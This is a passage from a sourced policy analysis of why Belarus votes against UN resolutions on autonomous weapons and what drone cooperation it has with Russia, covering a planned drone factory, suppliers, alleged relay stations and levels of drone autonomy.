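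Those four allies also voted for the autonomous weapons drafts in committee in 2023 and 2024, and Kazakhstan and Armenia co-sponsored the 2025 draft. An alliance with Russia therefore does not oblige a government to vote no. If dependence explains Belarus's votes, it must be because Belarus depends on Russia more deeply than the other allies do. Even that would not fully explain them, because Belarus depended on Russia just as heavily when it abstained on military AI and voted for the mine-ban treaty.

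Formal coordination is a second possibility, and it does set Belarus apart. Belarus and Russia coordinate foreign policy under the 1999 treaty that created the Union State, an arrangement for integrating the two countries. Their foreign ministries adopt multi-year programmes of joint action that extend to international organisations. But each country keeps its own seat and vote at the UN, and their disagreements over mines, testing and AI show that they do not always vote as a bloc. No public document shows the two ministries agreeing on how to vote on autonomous weapons.

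The third explanation is that Belarus agrees with Russia. On military AI, its complaints about unclear definitions and its preference for existing forums resemble Russia's. So does its account of the arms race, which the Belarusian Foreign Ministry has blamed partly on a policy of "peace through strength". Belarus may also have had its own reason to oppose the 2023 paragraph on conferences. Iran complained that the paragraph referred to an event that deliberately excluded certain states. In his Security Council speech on AI two years later, Ryzhenkov also objected to the exclusion of individual countries, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry. It is unclear whether the organisers of the event Iran meant had excluded Belarus.

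Yet other governments with similar views have voted differently. India told the committee in 2024 that the expert group was already dealing with the subject comprehensively and inclusively (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024). India's argument is close to Russia's, but India abstained. Agreement about the forum can explain why Belarus was reluctant to vote yes, but it is a weaker explanation for Belarus's fifteen no votes on the same paragraphs as Russia.

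Belarus most likely takes Russia's position as its starting point on this subject and softens it in a few places. It departs from that position more readily where it has its own treaty obligations or where abstaining is enough. This is an inference from the pattern of votes. The votes cannot confirm it, because the record does not show whether a delegation voted on instructions, out of courtesy or from conviction. Poland's votes show that governments with opposed interests can reject the same paragraphs.

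A change in Russia's position would be a better test. If Russia switched to abstaining and Belarus followed at once, coordination or deference would look much more likely than independent agreement. Russia has voted against every autonomous weapons resolution for which votes by country are known, so Belarus has not yet had to decide whether to follow such a change.

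## What military drone cooperation does Belarus have with Russia?

Belarus and Russia have announced one large joint drone project, a factory in Belarus, but it is unclear whether construction has begun. More seriously, Ukraine alleges that radio relays on Belarusian territory help Russian operators steer attack drones. No known Belarusian or joint drone selects its own targets, and drone cooperation explains little about how Belarus votes at the UN.

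### The planned factory

On 6 March 2025, Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko visited an exhibition of Russian drones in Minsk. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff to the Russian president, proposed a plant in Belarus that would make up to 100,000 drones a year, according to *Russia suggests building plant to manufacture UAVs in Belarus* (2025) by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. Oreshkin said the basic plan was to build the plant within one year. The plant would make all the key components and share a technological platform with factories in Russia.

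The two governments have been vague about whether the drones would be military. Oreshkin spoke of making both the economy and the "security sector" of Belarus sovereign. Officials listed farming, logistics, monitoring and education as the uses, and Lukashenko called the offer "a huge prospect for us" (Pozirk, *Russia to launch drone factory in Belarus*). Putin later told Lukashenko that Russia was ready to set up the plant and a drone laboratory, and called the project vital for the economy and logistics (Pozirk, *Putin offers Łukašenka to set up joint production of UAVs, drone laboratory*).

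Oreshkin's one-year deadline passed in March 2026. In its 2025 annual report, Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, still described the factory as something Moscow was considering, according to The Washington Times (2026). Other cooperation is openly civilian. In July 2026, the Belarusian television channel ONT reported agreements with Russia's Kaluga region on making agricultural drones.

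BelPol, a Warsaw-based group of former Belarusian security officials who oppose Lukashenko, reported in 2025 that another drone plant was under construction in the Frunzensky district of Minsk and had probably started partial production. The opposition news site Charter 97 covered the investigation in *A "secret Factory" For Drone Production Appeared In Minsk* (2025). The plant is officially private, but BelPol says that firms and employees close to Lukashenko run it. If so, it is a Belarusian project and may not be a joint one with Russia.

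*Belarus Becomes Putin's Weapons Workshop*, published by the Ukrainian government platform United24 Media, describes a third plant, which makes composite parts for drones. Belarus suspended that project in 2020 and revived it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Belarusian suppliers

Estimates of how many Belarusian firms work for Russia's arms industry range from 500 to more than 3,000. The lower figure comes from the Latvian service and BelPol, according to The Washington Times. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Imposed Sanctions on Self-Proclaimed President of Belarus Alexander Lukashenko* (2026), on the sanctions of 18 February 2026, gives the higher figure. This count is probably looser, because it includes any enterprise that supplies Russia with critically important machinery, equipment or components. Oleh Luhovskyi, a deputy head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence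 service, told The Washington Times that more than 80 per cent of Belarusian enterprises were filling Russian defence orders, which is implausible unless he meant the arms industry alone.

None of these figures is a count of drone suppliers. Luhovskyi said that Belarus supplies Russia with "unmanned systems", and BelPol said that one company, Zavod SVT, is involved in drones, but neither gave a model or a quantity. *Sanctions against Lukashenka. A shift in Ukraine's policy towards Belarus* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, also lists unmanned systems among Ukraine's reasons for the sanctions. The Ukrainian president's announcement mentions relay stations and missile components, but not drone deliveries.

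The claims about optics concern tanks and aircraft. *Dzmitry Pantus and the Transformation of Belarus's Defence Industry*, a profile published by the German political foundation KAS, states that the company Peleng works three shifts to supply thermal sights for Russian tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. In October 2026, BelPol alleged that a plant in Smorgon supplied Russia with machines for processing optics used in the Su-57 fighter, according to Militarnyi's *Belarusian Plant Supplies Russia With Machines for Processing Optics Used in Su-57* (2026).

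Belarus may find it hard to sell finished drones to the Russian military. According to the KAS profile, most Belarusian quadcopters have Chinese airframes, engines and controllers, and Belarusian firms add software, optics and munitions. Russian procurement rules require local content, so Dzmitry Pantus, who heads Belarus's State Military-Industrial Committee, has been trying to persuade Moscow that the Belarusian additions are enough. The profile cites no sources for this.

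It also credits Belarus with supplying the front with thousands of electronic warfare systems that jam or mislead drones. Pantus said in October 2026 that fighting drones was the main trend in his committee's work, according to SB News' *Chairman of State Authority for Military Industry*. On this evidence, Belarus may contribute more to stopping drones than to building them.

The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and others have sanctioned Pantus. The KAS profile attributes the sanctions to his support for the Belarusian authorities and the defence sector's involvement in regional conflicts. These grounds are much broader than drones. The listings are also accusations by governments, not court findings.

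### New drone units

Russia and Belarus have each created their own drone force. Russia announced in December 2024 that its force would be operational by the end of September 2025. Belarus followed in 2025 with a force inside its special forces and drone units in its artillery and mechanised brigades. *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2025) predicts that the two forces will coordinate their training and operations, but it does not document any joint drone training. It also says that Lukashenko, unlike Putin, does not believe drones will be enough to dominate the battlefield.

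### The relay stations

Russia's most common long-range attack drone, the Geran, is an Iranian design also known as the Shahed, and Yelabuga in Russia is a major production site, according to *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026). Russia's long-range attack drones are not Belarusian, but Ukraine accuses Belarus of helping to guide them.

An operator needs a radio link to see through a distant drone's camera and change its course. According to Meduza's *Zelensky says relay stations in Belarus that helped guide Russian drone strikes* (2026), Russian drones pass the signal to one another, but the chain starts at a ground station. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says one station has a range of up to 200 kilometres. He notes in Babel's *Turning off repeaters in Belarus will not stop Russian attacks* that Kyiv is 210 kilometres from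 the nearest point in Russia but only 140 from Belarus.

Ukraine says Russia installed the stations in the second half of 2025. On 19 June 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky gave Lukashenko a week to remove them and threatened that Ukraine would do so if he didn't. Zelensky later said they had gone offline on 22 June, but it was not known whether they had been dismantled.

In September, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said his service had identified six relay stations in Belarus and that some were working again, according to Reform.news' *Head Of Ukraine's Military Intelligence Says Relay Stations Have Resumed Operations* (2026). Meduza's *Kyiv says Belarus reactivated relays that helped Russian drones* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian border guard spokesman blamed the relays for a 13 September attack on a petrol station and a passenger train near the Polish border.

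Korkmaz (2026), in *Belarus Likely Resumed Relaying Russian Drones*, calls the resumption a well-corroborated allegation but not an established fact. He points out that every source for it is a Ukrainian official, a Ukrainian monitoring group or a Belarusian opposition outlet, and that no NATO or Lithuanian technical body has publicly confirmed it. NATO jets shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania on the night of 14–15 September, and preliminary data showed that it had come from Belarus, but a drone can cross Belarusian airspace without a relay there.

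It is also unclear how the drones get their signal. Beskrestnov says that, besides using the dedicated stations, Russian drones carry SIM cards that connect to Belarusian mobile networks near the border, and that the operators could block the cards but have not. If the drones rely on the SIM cards, Belarus would be tolerating the use of its ordinary phone network, which is a lesser form of cooperation than hosting military equipment. He also says Russia could install relays without the Belarusian authorities' knowledge, according to Reform.news' *Ukrainian Defence Minister's Adviser Says Russia May Still Be Using Relay Stations*.

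The June shutdown is better evidence because some reports of it come from Ukraine's opponents. *Lukashenko's Concessions to Kyiv Reflect Russia's Weakness* (Shraibman, 2026) reports that pro-war Russian bloggers complained on 21 June of disrupted mobile networks on the Belarusian-Ukrainian border. Their complaint fits the SIM-card explanation at least as well as the dedicated-station one. Shraibman adds that Lukashenko did not deny that the stations existed, although Belarusian propaganda claimed that Zelensky had invented them.

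Belarus's official replies have been general. Lukashenko's press service did not immediately respond to a request for comment in February, according to The Star's *Ukraine imposes sanctions against Belarus' Lukashenko for aiding Russia's war* (2026). Around the end of June, the Belarusian delegate told the UN Security Council that his country "does not participate in the armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security*, an automatic transcript. He said he saw no reason to answer the accusations again because Belarus had already commented on them in detail. At the same meeting, Ukraine said Russia had also launched attack drones from Belarus.

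### How autonomous are these drones?

Military drones differ in how much they leave to a human operator:

- **Remotely piloted:** a person steers the drone through its camera and chooses the target.
- **Programmed route:** the drone flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch.
- **Target tracking:** an operator picks an object on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it, even if the radio link fails.
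- **Target selection:** the drone searches an area, compares what its sensors detect with a target description in its software, and attacks a match without a further human decision.

In the UN debate, only drones that select their own targets count as lethal autonomous weapons systems. A drone can have several modes, and new software can add another, so its model name alone may not be enough to tell whether it qualifies.

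| System | Role | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Geran and Gerbera, with a relay | Russian long-range drones | Remotely piloted |
| Geran and Gerbera, without any radio link | Russian long-range drones | Programmed route |
| Berserk | Belarusian armed ground vehicle | Remotely controlled, up to 5 km |
| Chekan and Lovchiy | Belarusian loitering munitions | Not established |
| Output of the planned factory | Not announced | Not established |

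The relays, if they exist, give people more control over the drones. Beskrestnov says that without them Russia could only send drones to preset GPS coordinates, and its operators could not change a route in flight or look for Ukrainian air defences. He cited a drone that flew above a highway, turned along a railway line and hit a petrol station in the town of Malyn, which he considered typical of manual control by camera. A drone that navigates by recognising landmarks might fly a similar path, so the path does not prove that a person was steering. Still, the most serious allegation about Belarus concerns remote piloting, which the UN resolutions do not address.

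It is unclear whether the Chekan and Lovchiy can choose their own targets. A loitering munition circles over an area before it strikes, and either an operator or software can choose the target. The KAS profile reports that Belarus has begun serial production of both, but it does not describe how they find targets. The sources also differ on what the Chekan does, since PISM describes it only as a target-acquisition drone.

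Russia's plans for military AI, as PISM summarises Putin's announcements, include using it to collect and analyse data from drones, which is different from letting a drone choose what to attack. Jamming gives both armies a reason to want more autonomy, because a drone that tracks or selects targets by itself can finish an attack after losing its radio link. Russia also controls drones through fibre-optic cable, which is a simpler solution to jamming.

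### Does military interest explain the votes?

The day after the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, a JIJI Press report in Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), explained the four votes against it by describing Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as "actively looking to use AI for military purposes". The article offers no evidence for any of them. The claim is credible for Russia but only possible, and unproven, for Belarus, since a country can make drones without using AI in them.

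Even if the claim were true, it would not explain the votes. If interest in military AI explained opposition to the resolutions, India and Mali would have had to lose that interest within a year, because both dropped their opposition in 2024. Belarus also abstained on the resolutions about military AI itself, which a government trying to protect its military AI plans would be unlikely to do.

States with much larger drone programmes have also voted differently from Belarus. Ukraine will make about eight or nine million FPV drones, small craft flown through a camera, in 2026, according to the soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov in Charter 97's *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов* (2026). The Belarusian factory at full capacity would make little more than one per cent of that number, though its drones may be larger. Janes reported in February 2026 that Ukraine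 had also requested thousands of AI-guided drones from a joint venture between Auterion and Airlogix. Ukraine has an urgent military reason to avoid limits on autonomous weapons, yet it voted for the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024.

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained both times. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the states that abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. The United States had a large drone programme throughout, so the programme alone cannot explain its switch from yes to no in 2025.

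The newer projects also came too late to have caused Belarus's votes against the two resolutions in 2023 and 2024. Russia proposed the factory in March 2025, Belarus set up its drone force the same year, and Ukraine dates the relay stations to the second half of 2025. An older interest in drones could have played a part, since Belarus has treated drone production as a priority since the early 2010s.

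Belarus could also have voted yes without closing a drone factory or cancelling a contract. Even if it feared a later treaty, it would have more to lose from offending Russia, its main customer, than from limits on its own drones. It would depend on Russia just as much if it made no drones. About 70 per cent of Belarusian exports go there, the analyst Katia Glod told The Washington Times.
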